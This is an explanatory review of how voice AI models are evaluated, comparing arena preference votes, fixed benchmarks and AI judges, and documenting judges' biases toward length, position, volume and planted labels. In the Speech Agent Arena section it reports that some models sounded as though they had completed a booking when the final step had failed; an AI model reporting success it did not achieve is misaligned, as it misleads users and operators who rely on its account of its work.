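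As part of that argument, Singh and colleagues compared the three versions with Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% when 70% of the training data came from the arena, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replies that the comparison used a fixed set of 500 requests and an AI judge, and doesn't represent its live votes. That is a fair objection to the exact number, but the experiment still shows that a model can improve a lot on one kind of comparison without improving elsewhere.

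Access to the votes was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. It also says that any company may test unreleased models, and that the rules for these tests have been public since March 2024.

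The site has changed some of its practices since the dispute. In July 2025, it began giving more weight to votes on models that appear rarely, which made the ratings fairer but widened their margins of error. Since September 2025, if a company tested a model anonymously before release, the site has marked the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. This should remove most of the luck from the published score.

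Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to publish every private score and to set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time. The site's current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, includes neither measure. Companies may still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before the test is complete. Leaderboard readers can't tell how many versions a company tried or how the unlisted ones scored.

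## What have human preference tests found, and do they agree with fixed benchmarks?

Human preferences match fixed benchmarks fairly well in some tests and hardly at all in others. The preference tests also give conflicting results. One ranks OpenAI's GPT Realtime 1.5 above the model it replaced, and another ranks it below. The tests differ in who votes, which languages they speak, and whether they talk to the models or only listen to recordings.

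### Spoken questions, written answers

In an early test of this kind, Talk Arena, Li, Held and colleagues (2025) paid 484 people in the United States to speak to six systems and vote on their written answers (*Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models*). Participants could ask anything they would expect a voice assistant to handle. They recorded one request at a time, read answers from two anonymous systems and picked the better one or neither. The text appeared one character at a time because the chunks in which systems produce it might have revealed which system wrote each answer. Each of the 15 possible pairs received 500 votes, for a total of 7,500.

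The winner was a pipeline in which Whisper transcribed the request and a small Llama 3 model answered it. DiVA, an end-to-end model that learned from a text model's answers, came second. GPT-4o had the best record on fixed benchmarks but finished behind both.

The types of request help explain this result. Li and colleagues listened to 100 of the recordings and found that half asked for facts, 17% asked for advice, 16% were chat and 10% asked the system to carry out a task. The words alone are usually enough for such requests, so a pipeline loses little by discarding tone of voice.

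About 45% of participants explained their choices. In a sample of 100 explanations, these were the most common reasons:

| Reason | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | 31% |
| Helpfulness, including whether the system refused to answer | 24% |
| Answering in the right language | 12% |
| Accuracy | 11% |
| Human-likeness | 11% |

Voters disagreed about human-likeness, with some wanting a friendly answer and others preferring a system that admitted it couldn't have opinions. Most of the reasons voters gave concern the quality of the text, which favours systems with a good text model. Even the complaints about language may have little to do with how well the models process speech, since some had been trained on Thai or Chinese and occasionally replied in those languages.

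Only 7 of the 100 sampled recordings had background noise, such as music or other people's voices. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be from 3% to 14%, but most votes clearly came from quiet recordings. The test also left out people outside the United States, people who had never used a chatbot, and conversations longer than one request.

### Why the benchmarks missed the winner

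Li and colleagues also ran the systems on 20 speech datasets, covering tasks such as detecting sarcasm, guessing a speaker's age and answering questions about a recording. No dataset produced a ranking close to the voters'. The highest Kendall's tau was 0.33, which means that the dataset put ten of the 15 pairs of systems in the same order as the voters did and reversed the other five. A random ranking of six systems would agree with the votes at least this well almost a quarter of the time. For text models, by contrast, the researchers cite correlations above 0.8 between several popular benchmarks and Chatbot Arena.

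Combining datasets helped only a little. After the researchers removed 15 datasets that overlapped too much with others, scores on the rest explained 30% of the variation in preferences. Only two datasets had a significant positive relationship with the votes. One contained questions about recorded speech that a system could answer from a transcript, which fits the pipeline's success. The other tested whether systems could identify the speaker's age, and every system did worse than chance, so voters can't have been rewarding skill at that task.

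The design of the study probably weakened the match between benchmark scores and people's preferences. The researchers could afford to test only the six best of nine systems with people, and systems of similar quality are harder to rank. Many of the datasets also tested skills that the participants' requests rarely needed. These benchmarks were therefore poor guides to what people wanted from a voice assistant that writes its answers, though they may still have measured hearing accurately.

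### Votes inside everyday conversations

Voice Showdown collects votes from people who are using voice models for their own purposes on Scale AI's chat platform. According to VentureBeat, they get free access to leading models in return for occasional votes. They speak more than 60 languages, and over a third of the model comparisons are in a language other than English.

In a battle, the platform sends the user's latest request both to the model they are talking to and to a second model. The user could recognise the first model by its voice, so it switches to another voice from its own catalogue. The second model uses a voice of the same gender, in case users prefer male or female voices. Both answers start together once the slower model is ready, and the user has to hear at least three seconds of each before voting. Gosai and colleagues found that users had almost no preference for the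 model they had been using, which suggests that they did not recognise it.

More than half of the battles come after the first turn of a conversation, so the votes also reflect how well models follow the earlier turns. However, the platform excludes requests under five seconds, and users can't interrupt the models. Until the test's public launch, the users were people who already did work for Scale, who may have more experience with AI than most.

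The platform updates its rankings daily. These are the ratings from 18 March 2026 for models that reply in speech, with Qwen 3 Omni fixed at 1,000:

| Model, replying in speech | Rating | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio | 1,060 | 1,075 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 1,059 | 1,102 |
| Grok Voice | 1,024 | 1,093 |
| Qwen 3 Omni | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| GPT Realtime | 962 | 1,015 |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 920 | 973 |

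Voters preferred longer answers, even when they had to listen to them. GPT-4o Audio and Grok Voice lead once scores are adjusted for length and formatting. The adjustment appears to raise the score of every model except Qwen, because Qwen gives long answers and its score is held fixed as the reference point. In effect, Qwen loses the credit it had received for length and drops from fourth place to fifth.

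A separate ranking covers models that take in speech and reply in text:

| Model, replying in text | Rating | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,073 | 1,044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,068 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 1,019 | 1,015 |
| Qwen 3 Omni | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Voxtral Small | 925 | 941 |
| Gemma 3n | 918 | 943 |
| GPT Realtime | 875 | 926 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 729 | 797 |

Here, formatting such as headings and lists had the largest effect on votes. Style control lowered the scores of the two Gemini models by 25 to 29 points and raised the score of GPT Realtime, which writes more plainly, by 51 points. The ranking hardly changed, though. Gemma 3n overtook Voxtral Small by two points, well within the margin of error.

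### A 42-point lead and a three-to-one record

GPT Realtime 1.5 is newer than GPT Realtime but has a lower rating. Gosai and colleagues report that it lost roughly three out of four direct comparisons with its predecessor. The ratings suggest a much closer contest. On the usual Elo scale, GPT Realtime's lead of 962 to 920 predicts that it will win

1 / (1 + 10^(−42/400)) = 1 / 1.785 = 56%

of the time. Winning three out of four would take a lead of about 191 points. Style control doesn't resolve the conflict, because the lead is still 42 points afterwards.

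Ties might explain part of the difference. They count as half a win in the ratings, and Scale may have left them out when it counted three losses in four. But to explain the whole difference, about 76% of the battles between the two models would have to be ties. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If GPT Realtime's true win rate were 56%, a result of 75% would already be surprising after about 26 battles, and ratings with margins of 10 to 15 points normally require thousands of votes. Scale might convert strengths to points differently, but the conversion would have to differ by a factor of more than four.

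The most likely explanation is that a single rating summarises a model's results against every opponent. If GPT Realtime 1.5 does badly against GPT Realtime but relatively well against other models, the gap between their ratings will understate how badly it does in the direct comparison. For a company deciding whether to replace GPT Realtime with version 1.5, direct comparisons are therefore more useful than the ratings, especially if they are in the languages its customers speak.

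### What the rating leaves out

GPT Realtime 1.5 won fewer than half of its battles in every language except English, so its overall rating may understate how well it serves English speakers. It replied in English to about 20% of prompts in other languages, twice the share for GPT Realtime. GPT-4o Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio each made this mistake about 7% of the time. One user reported that GPT Realtime 1.5 mistook a Nigerian language for incoherent speech and suggested mental health assistance, while Qwen 3 Omni recognised the language.

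Replies in the wrong language were most common on prompts under about eight seconds, which give a model little speech to identify the language from. They occurred with widely spoken languages such as Hindi, Spanish and Arabic. Models that can reply in either speech or text made far fewer of these mistakes in text, although they received the user's audio directly in both cases. Errors in processing the audio therefore can't be the only cause, and Gosai and colleagues suspect that the models had too little multilingual training in producing speech.

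Gosai and colleagues found that no model was best in every language. GPT-4o Audio led in Arabic and Turkish, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio led in French. Results also varied by voice. One model's best voice won 30 percentage points more often than its worst, but the model's rating combines the results for all its voices.

After choosing between two spoken answers, users can say whether the losing model misheard them, gave an answer with poor content or sounded worse. Mishearing was the most common problem on prompts under 10 seconds, at 38% of failures, while poor content was the most common on prompts over 40 seconds, at 31%. Poor content also rose from 23% of failures on the first turn of a conversation to 43% from the eleventh turn onwards.

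These labels are users' guesses. A user who gets an irrelevant answer can't always tell whether the model failed to recognize the words or misinterpreted the question. Sometimes the cause is clear, as when a user mentioned an interview with "Quest Management" and the model's answer was about risk management.

Mishearing rose by about 12% overall on the noisiest quarter of recordings, and the increase also varied between models. It was about twice the average for GPT Realtime 1.5 and smallest for the leading Gemini models. The rating alone would not have shown this difference.

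### The same two models in the opposite order

Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* gives the newer model, GPT Realtime 1.5, a rating of 1,000 and GPT Realtime 944, with a margin of error of 27 points. In both arenas the gap is larger than the margin of error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The choice of voters and requests may help explain GPT Realtime 1.5's result in the Speech Agent Arena. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), paid and screened participants call both models with the same assigned request. The published examples are in English and cover everyday matters such as a dental appointment or a pool's opening hours. Calls like these are less likely to expose the model's trouble with other languages and short prompts. Because participants follow a scenario, the test also leaves out the requests people would make on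 their own and how they would phrase them.

The two arenas also treat speed differently. Voice Showdown makes the faster model wait for the slower one, while callers in the Speech Agent Arena experience any delay and tend to prefer faster models. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the highest-rated model, took 0.96 seconds to start speaking, and Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus, the lowest-rated, took 1.54 seconds.

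This arena also lets researchers compare preference with success on the same kind of call. In 15 of the 35 scenarios, the model has to take an action, such as placing a takeaway order, and a separate test checks whether it took the right one.

| System | Preference rating | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (minimal reasoning) | 1,046 | 74.6% |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 1,000 | 85.1% |
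| GPT Realtime | 944 | 89.4% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 | 908 | 94.7% |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Flash Realtime | 797 | 29.1% |

The leaderboard lists 21 systems, which make 210 pairs. The system that callers preferred also completed more tasks in 123 of these pairs and fewer in 85, and there were two ties. This gives a Kendall's tau of 0.18, which is low enough that it could be due to chance.

Preference votes measure how a call felt to the caller, who can't see whether a booking has gone through. Artificial Analysis found that some models sounded as though they had completed a request when the final step had failed. A caller might be happy with such a conversation and only later find out that the booking wasn't made, so a company has to check separately that bookings go through.

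Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes an overall index that gives a quarter of the weight each to human preference, task success, a test of spoken reasoning and a benchmark of agents' performance. A pleasant but unreliable model can't lead the index on preference alone, but two models with opposite strengths can get the same total.

### Ten minutes with one assistant

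*Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026) found a closer match between human opinion and fixed benchmarks. In the study, 776 native English speakers from the United States each talked to one of seven models for ten minutes. About a fifth of the conversations were free chat. In the rest, participants had a goal, and in half of those the assistant had to use software, for instance to book a flight or manage a calendar.

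Participants rated their own conversation from 1 to 6 for overall satisfaction and four narrower qualities, and did not compare two models. The researchers also tested the models on 40 tasks from five benchmarks, about 16,000 items in all, and averaged the results.

| Model | Satisfaction | Understanding of speech | Naturalness | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 4.98 | 5.37 | 4.37 | 0.575 |
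| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.66 | 5.19 | 4.22 | 0.589 |
| GPT-4o mini, in a pipeline | 4.51 | 5.16 | 4.13 | 0.498 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 4.21 | 4.87 | 4.00 | 0.575 |
| Voxtral Small | 3.98 | 4.62 | 3.85 | 0.507 |
| GPT-4o mini Audio | 3.69 | 4.74 | 3.55 | 0.466 |
| Ultravox | 3.34 | 4.04 | 3.06 | 0.384 |

Across seven models, benchmark scores and satisfaction had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean that the models lie exactly on a straight line. With so few models, this estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.98, so the true relationship could be weak or almost perfect. The correlation falls to 0.72 without Ultravox, which was last on both measures.

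Participants rated every model higher for understanding speech than for overall satisfaction. They mentioned a robotic way of speaking in 42.8% of complaints and poor speech recognition in only 8.7%. Gan and colleagues conclude that speech recognition is largely solved. That may be true for the people they tested, but native speakers from one country are the easiest case for most recognisers, and mishearing was the main problem with short prompts on Voice Showdown. The complaints about robotic voices are also weak evidence about the models, since five of the seven spoke through the same separate text-to-speech system.

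People's complaints were a poor guide to what satisfied them. Naturalness had the weakest correlation with satisfaction (0.63), while answer quality and task success each correlated with it at about 0.78. Users may notice an awkward voice and still be satisfied if the assistant answers well and completes the task.

### Why 0.98 is less impressive than it looks

Gan and colleagues then tried to predict satisfaction more accurately from fewer items. They selected 100 benchmark items and gave each a weight, so that a model's predicted satisfaction was

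prediction = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀₀s₁₀₀

where each s is the model's score on one item, each w is that item's weight, and b is a constant. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.978 with the real ratings.

With 100 weights and only seven models, countless combinations of weights can reproduce the models' ratings exactly, and most of them would predict a new model's rating badly. The researchers used ridge regression, which favours small weights and so makes extreme combinations less likely, but it can't supply the missing information about how other models would behave.

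They tested the method by leaving out one model, fitting the weights to the other six, and predicting the ratings of all seven. They did this once for each model and averaged the correlations. In every round, six of the seven predictions were therefore for models whose ratings they had used to fit the weights.

If a method reproduced the six known ratings perfectly and always guessed their average for the seventh model, its average correlation on the ratings in the table above would be 0.91, even though it used no information about the seventh model. The improvement from 0.85 to 0.98 is therefore mostly a result of how the researchers scored the predictions.

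Gan and colleagues acknowledge that the test inflates the figures and use it mainly to compare ways of choosing items. When they counted only the predictions for models left out of the fit, weighted subsets with more than ten items still did better than unweighted scores. The weights probably capture something about what users like, but 0.98 overstates the accuracy to expect for a new model.

The unweighted scores still matched human opinion better than the benchmarks in Talk Arena did, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.67 compared with at most 0.33. One reason is that Gan and colleagues averaged 40 tasks, which cancels out some of the quirks of each, whereas the Talk Arena figure is for single datasets. Their tasks were also closer to what the participants did, including following instructions and using software, and their models differed more in quality, as Ultravox shows. The two studies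 can both be right, because a broad average of relevant tasks can separate good assistants from poor ones even if single benchmarks can't rank several good ones.

### Judging recorded conversations

In some tests the voters only listen. This lets researchers give every model exactly the same audio, but when a model mishandles a request, the voter isn't the person who made it.

In *S2S-Arena* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), 19 Mandarin-speaking researchers made 432 comparisons, each between two spoken answers to a prepared request. Some requests were synthetic speech and others human, and some had background noise. GPT-4o Realtime came first. Two of the other systems used the same language model and voice but different speech recognisers. The one with Whisper was rated 1,207 and the one with SenseVoice 1,025, and the paper concludes that the recogniser makes a significant difference. But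 the SenseVoice system was rated higher on two of the four types of task, and 432 votes give only about 29 for each pair of systems. None of the voters were ordinary users.

*MTalk-Bench* recruited a wider group of voters online. Du and colleagues kept 1,602 of their votes on answers to scripted conversations. Native English speakers recorded the scripts, and the researchers added real background sounds to some recordings and used software to imitate children and elderly people. The test included no real speakers with other accents and no unscripted speech.

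Voters preferred the longer answer 56.5% of the time. They also heard answers from people, without knowing it, and rated four of the ten AI models above the human answers. The researchers separately had human raters score the same systems against a list of yes-or-no criteria. The two rankings agreed well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 across the ten models and the human answers, but mostly because the weakest models came last in both. Among the top four models, the two rankings put four of the six pairs in opposite order. GPT-4o Realtime was first on the criteria and fourth in the votes. Du and colleagues therefore warn against drawing strong conclusions from small differences in either ranking.

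For the Real World VoiceEQ test, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026, *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*) collected 48,053 ratings of 15 systems that reply in speech. The raters, mainly English speakers in the United States, Britain and Canada, listened through headphones to the systems' answers to prerecorded callers. The test contains only 50 scenarios, so the ratings are better evidence of what listeners think of these particular calls than of how they would judge the wider range of calls a system might receive.

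Different systems led on different qualities. A pipeline from Deepgram had the most natural voice, a pipeline from Inworld responded most appropriately to emotionally ambiguous speech, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live was best at steering a hostile caller back to the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio led on robustness, but that score averages calls on a bad line with calls from urgent and hostile customers. A system that handles hostile customers well could therefore score highly even if it does poorly on bad lines.

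Ayllon and colleagues also tested whether hearing the caller's tone improved the answers. They gave each system the same requests as audio and as transcripts. On ten scripted scenarios, ten of the 15 systems did better with the audio. On nine scenarios that were more natural, only four did better with the audio, and ten did worse. Nine systems did better with audio on one set and worse on the other, so whether a system appears to benefit from hearing the caller can depend on the choice of scenarios.

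## Can an AI judge replace the human listener?

An AI judge can largely replace people for checking the words of an answer, as long as people have written down what a good answer must contain. Judges that listen to the answer are less dependable. They can roughly rank a wide range of systems, but they often get single comparisons wrong, and changing the volume or order of the clips can change their verdict.

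Researchers already rely on AI judges because people are slow and expensive. Such judges produced some of the scores in *VoiceBench* and all the pass rates in *Audio MultiChallenge*.

### Reading an answer or hearing it

Most AI judges read text instead of listening to speech. Some voice models produce text along with their speech, and Gosai and colleagues give that text to the judge. Other researchers run the spoken answer through a speech recogniser first. Either way, the judge gets no information about tone, pace or pronunciation. The model's own text also doesn't show what the voice actually said. If the voice slurs "eleven fifteen" so that it sounds like "eleven fifty", a judge reading that text passes the answer even though the listener hears the wrong time. A recogniser might transcribe the slurred word as it sounds, but it might also infer the right word from context or introduce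 an error of its own.

An AI judge that reads only a transcript can't tell whether a model fulfilled some requests. Jiang and colleagues give the example of reciting a tongue twister at three different speeds, where the transcript would look the same if the speed never changed. A judge that listens to the audio could notice the difference, but it can also mishear words and react to sounds that have nothing to do with quality.

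Human and AI judges can score one answer by itself, compare two answers, or check an answer against a list of requirements. Scoring is convenient, but AI judges use a scale poorly. *Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o Audio on pairs of speech clips that people had already rated for quality. When the model compared the two clips directly, it picked the one people had rated higher in 65.5% to 70.5% of pairs, depending on the dataset. When it scored each clip separately from 1 to 5, its scores favoured the one people had rated higher in only 46.5% to 52.8% of pairs, which is about chance. Comparing answers avoids the need for a scale but, like a human vote, can't show whether either answer is good.

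A list of requirements gives an absolute result and makes the judge's task easier. In *MultiChallenge* (2025), the text benchmark that *Audio MultiChallenge* adapts, AI judges agreed with experienced human raters 36% of the time when the judges read a whole conversation and decided for themselves whether the last answer was good, and 93% of the time when they answered a yes-or-no question that a person had written for that conversation. Much of the judging therefore still depends on people, who have to decide in advance what matters in each conversation.

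### Agreement about the words

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge answers as text. They report that its verdicts correlated strongly with people's for the spoken questions from SD-QA. However, a constant difference doesn't affect correlation, so a judge that scored every answer one point higher than people did could still correlate perfectly with them.

For yes-or-no checks, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

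κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants that deal with several speakers, provides the numbers for an example. Its judge passed 60.2% of the checks and people passed 61.9%. If both had decided at random at those rates, they would have agreed on a pass 37% of the time and on a fail 15% of the time, or 52.4% in all. They actually agreed on 82.6%:

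κ = (0.826 − 0.524) / (1 − 0.524) = 0.63

The human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.56, so the judge did about as well as an extra annotator. But the annotators could see the judge's textual evidence while they worked, and they might have agreed with the judge less if they had listened for themselves.

Gosai and colleagues report that their judge, which works through the 1,712 requirements in *Audio MultiChallenge*, agreed with people 93% of the time. Agreement on whole answers may be lower, because an answer passes only if it meets every requirement, and there are nearly four per conversation. If the 93% refers to single checks and disagreements fell at random, the judge would agree with people on all four checks for only about 75% of answers (0.93⁴ = 0.75). Agreement on whether an answer passes is probably higher than that, because disagreements tend to cluster in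 difficult conversations and an answer that breaks two requirements still fails if the judge misses one.

Even high agreement of this kind is not evidence about how the voice sounds. *Audio MultiChallenge* checks content, such as whether a shopping list includes oat milk. If the voice mumbled the whole list, the text would stay the same, and a judge and a person reading it would still agree that oat milk was on the list.

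### How well can a judge listen?

Manakul and colleagues tested GPT-4o Audio on differences that a transcript leaves out. For example, it had to decide which of two clips was faster, or whether the same person was speaking in both. Two people who had not labelled the original data took the same tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%. The third column shows results for the researchers' best overall method, which joins the clips into one recording and adds four solved examples.

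| Task | Basic prompt | Joined clips and examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two pronunciations of a word match? | 46.0% | 66.5% | 69.5% |
| Which clip is faster? | 46.9% | 55.3% | 77.8% |
| Is it the same speaker? | 61.5% | 70.0% | 83.0% |
| Which English clip is more natural? | 70.5% | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| Which Mandarin clip has better quality? | 70.5% | 74.5% | 78.0% |
| Which Thai clip has better pronunciation? | 65.5% | 64.0% | 77.5% |

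With a basic prompt, the model did no better than guessing when judging pronunciation and speed. The better method brought it close to human performance on pronunciation but helped little with speed.

A judge that makes this many mistakes can still rank systems well. The researchers turned about 7,800 text comparisons from Chatbot Arena into synthetic speech and asked GPT-4o Audio to choose the first answer, the second or a tie. It matched the original voter only 55.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, but its ranking of the models correlated at 0.97 with the voters' ranking. Over thousands of comparisons, mistakes largely cancel out as long as they don't favour a particular model. A judge that read Whisper's transcripts of the same speech ranked the models equally well, which is unsurprising because the original voters had only seen text.

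A harder test used 82 requests that depend on delivery, such as telling a bedtime story in a whisper. Four people made 508 comparisons between the answers of 13 systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ranking of the systems had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking. This rose to 0.91 when it judged each pair separately on words, expression and sound quality, and the majority vote decided the winner. The wide range of systems made it easier to match the human ranking, since people's favourite won 80% of its comparisons and their least favourite won 12%. The judge was less accurate in the middle of the ranking, where people placed one system third and a Llama 3 pipeline seventh, but the judge placed them sixth and third.

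Jiang and colleagues checked two AI judges against the human voters in *S2S-Arena*. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices matched the human votes in 82.9% of comparisons (a kappa of 0.66), and Qwen2.5-Omni's matched in 73.2% (0.47). They then used Gemini to judge 1,001 further comparisons. Qwen2.5-Omni came first, seven Elo points ahead of GPT-4o Realtime, while Doubao came third despite beating both of them in direct comparisons. Gemini's choices differ from people's about one time in six, so they can't settle a ranking this close.

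### What sways a listening judge

AI judges favour longer answers, as human voters often do. Manakul and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that people had rated as ties, where one answer was longer than the other. Every judge they tested preferred the longer answer significantly more often than the shorter one, although the prompt included an instruction to ignore length.

Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, tested the effect of length separately from that of content. They asked AI judges which clip had the better speech quality in each of 149 pairs. Each pair had a concise sentence and a fuller one with the same meaning, spoken in the same synthetic voice. They also lengthened the concise clips by adding silence or repeating them. Other clips differed only in volume, or came from actors who read the same sentence in different moods. Fifteen people compared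 60 of the pairs. The table shows how often five AI judges preferred the changed clip. A tie counts as half, so 50% means no preference.

| Change to the clip | Judges' average | Range across judges | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller wording | 71% | 57% to 85% | 55% |
| Added silence | 41% | 8% to 53% | – |
| Repeated sentence | 46% | 36% to 52% | – |
| 6 dB louder | 58% | 54% to 62% | 61% |
| Happy instead of neutral | 53% | 47% to 60% | 41% |
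| Sad instead of neutral | 40% | 33% to 56% | 22% |

The judges favored extra words, even though the question was about speech quality and people had no clear preference. They did not favor longer duration by itself.

Volume is a less obvious case. Huo and colleagues count the judges' preference for louder clips as an error, because turning up the volume doesn't improve the speech. But the human listeners preferred the louder clips at least as strongly as the judges did, so a judge that imitated people perfectly would make the same error. People compared only 12 pairs for volume, so the human figure is rough. The judges' written explanations didn't reveal the problem. One judge, UniSRM, never used the words "loud" or "volume" in its explanations for these clips and wrote about naturalness and prosody.

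The order of the clips can matter more than any of these changes. In the comparisons of wording, one specialised judge chose the second clip in 91.6% of the pairs where it picked a winner, while UniSRM chose the first more often. The judges in *Audio Judge* were more consistent when they compared the content of answers, and GPT-4o Audio gave the same verdict in both orders for 89.8% of pairs. But when asked which clip was faster, it chose the second clip in both orders 49.2% of the time. Its position bias grew as the clips became closer in quality, which is where a tester most needs a reliable judge.

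Park, Chan and colleagues reported more extreme cases in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026). They joined a clean clip and one with noise as powerful as the voice into a single recording, gave it to the judges, and then repeated the test with the clips in the opposite order. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking chose the same position both times for every pair, and GPT-Audio did so for 97% of pairs, compared with 5% for Gemini 3 Flash.

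The same study tested whether judges copy information from their instructions, and found that they mostly copied what they couldn't check by listening. Some testing methods help the judge by giving it a label from another program, such as an emotion classifier. Park and colleagues deliberately supplied wrong labels. From audio alone, six judges chose the right emotion from eight options 13% to 68% of the time. When they also received a wrong label, five of them were right 10% of the time or less. But four judges could identify the spoken language almost perfectly, and those four ignored wrong language labels.

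The label's position in the prompt also mattered. GPT-Audio repeated a wrong emotion label 45% of the time when the label came after the question and 99% of the time when it appeared as a hint in the scoring instructions.

### What the remedies fix

The standard remedy for position bias is to present each pair in both orders and average the verdicts. If the judge picks the same position twice, its votes cancel out. This keeps the bias out of the ranking, but it doesn't supply the missing judgement. Suppose a judge sticks to one position for a share ℓ of pairs, and picks the right clip in a share c of the others. Its accuracy over both orders is

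accuracy = ℓ/2 + (1 − ℓ) × c

because a judge that sticks to one position is right in one order and wrong in the other. Gemini 3 Flash compared the naturalness of clips that people had rated at least one point apart. It stuck to one position for 42% of pairs and had an accuracy of 69%, so

c = (0.69 − 0.21) / 0.58 = 0.83

One AI judge gave consistent verdicts for only 58% of pairs, and 83% of those verdicts were right. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking gave no consistent verdicts, so averaging its verdicts cannot reveal a preference.

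Some testers swap the order of the answers and record a tie when the judge's two verdicts conflict, but this can make the judgments less accurate. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared this method with other remedies on five AI judges of text. On ordinary conversations, it raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On questions where one answer is always clearly better, it lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points, because every tie there is a mistake.

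Telling a judge to ignore length and position has little effect. When Huo and colleagues added this instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro's preference for fuller wording fell only from 70.1% to 69.5%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and scores on several criteria, combined with swapping, worked better for some of the judges Soumik tested. Agreement with people on ordinary conversations rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did not improve for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

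The biases differ between model families. Soumik had the judges compare answers with versions lengthened by filler, then subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter version from the share for the longer one. The result was +0.44 for Llama 3.3, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, close to zero for GPT-4o (−0.04), and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which chose the shorter version slightly more often. A correction that works for Llama could therefore introduce a bias in Claude.

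Remedies for listening judges depend just as much on the model. Joining clips into one recording helped GPT-4o Audio in *Audio Judge*. It also helped Gemini 3 Flash recognise speakers in Park and colleagues' tests, where the model was right 88% of the time with joined clips but always chose the same position with separate ones. For GPT-Audio, separate clips reduced the habit of choosing by position on the clean and noisy pairs from 97% to 61%. But its accuracy then fell to 39%, which means that most of its consistent verdicts were for the noisy clip.

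Huo and colleagues recommend equalising the volume and trimming silence before the clips go to the judge. This is simpler because it works for any judge, but it isn't suitable if the test is meant to measure volume or pauses. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compares GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with people on telecoms and retail calls, and recommends that people keep judging the qualities that depend on context.

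### Are people a sound standard?

All these agreement figures are based on the assumption that people's opinions are correct. Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* They took recordings of 20 Japanese learners of English and four Americans, removed the background noise with software, and made further copies with three programs that break speech down and rebuild it. The 320 listeners, half of them native speakers of English and half of Japanese, gave 15,360 ratings from 1 to 5, with each rating following one of four instructions.

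The ratings below are for the recordings that had only had their noise removed, so every voice belongs to a real person.

| Listeners and question | American speakers | Japanese speakers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: how natural? | 4.28 | 2.75 | 1.53 |
| English: how human-like? | 3.95 | 2.89 | 1.06 |
| Japanese: how natural? | 4.23 | 3.33 | 0.90 |
| Japanese: how human-like? | 4.00 | 3.65 | 0.35 |

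A real person should score well for sounding human, whatever their accent. Differences in recording quality are unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups, because an automatic measure of sound quality gave both nearly the same score after noise removal. Asking about human-likeness reduced the effect of accent and showed the differences between the rebuilding programs most clearly. Japanese listeners, who were more used to the accent, were better at telling it apart from software faults. A company that asks a general panel how natural its Japanese-accented voice sounds will partly measure what the panel thinks of the accent.

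Onda and colleagues found a similar problem in three programs that predict listeners' ratings, UTMOS, UTMOSv2 and SSL-MOS, which all gave the Americans higher scores. Among the Japanese speakers, UTMOS gave lower scores to those with stronger accents, as people did, but SSL-MOS did the opposite. On single clips of Japanese speakers, the programs' scores correlated at only 0.14 to 0.26 with English listeners' ratings of naturalness, and at 0.28 to 0.42 with their ratings of human-likeness. The programs therefore reproduce some of people's bias but are not a good substitute for their ratings.

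Huo and colleagues found no consistent preference for any accent in their six judges, but they tested a small set of voices and warn that the result doesn't guarantee fairness.

### When the judge mishears the same word

An AI judge that listens to the audio might misrecognize the same speech as the model it is testing. Suppose a caller with a strong accent asks for the last train, and the assistant mistakes this for "fast train" and answers accordingly. If the judge uses a similar speech encoder, it may make the same mistake and mark the answer as correct. The score would then be too high for the accents and noises that current models handle worst.

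This is an inference, since none of these audits measured whether judges and the models they test mishear the same requests. Two findings make it plausible. *MultiChallenge* suggests that unaided judges agreed so poorly with people because the same models solved fewer than half of the tasks. Park and colleagues found that judges were most easily misled about what they couldn't hear. Manakul and colleagues did find that GPT-4o Audio kept 73% to 93% of its verdicts when they added white noise almost as powerful as the speech, but the unchanged verdicts could have been wrong both with and without the noise.

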